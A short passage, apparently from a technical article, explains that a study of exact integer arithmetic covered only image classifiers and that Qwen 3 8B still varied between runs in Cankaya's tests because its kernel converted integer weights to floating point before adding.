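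The study covered only image classifiers, which consist mostly of convolutions and linear layers. Language models also use softmax and normalisation, which often stay in floating point. Storing the weights as integers doesn't by itself make the sums exact. The version of Qwen 3 8B that varied from run to run in Cankaya's tests had integer weights, but its kernel converted them to floating point before adding.
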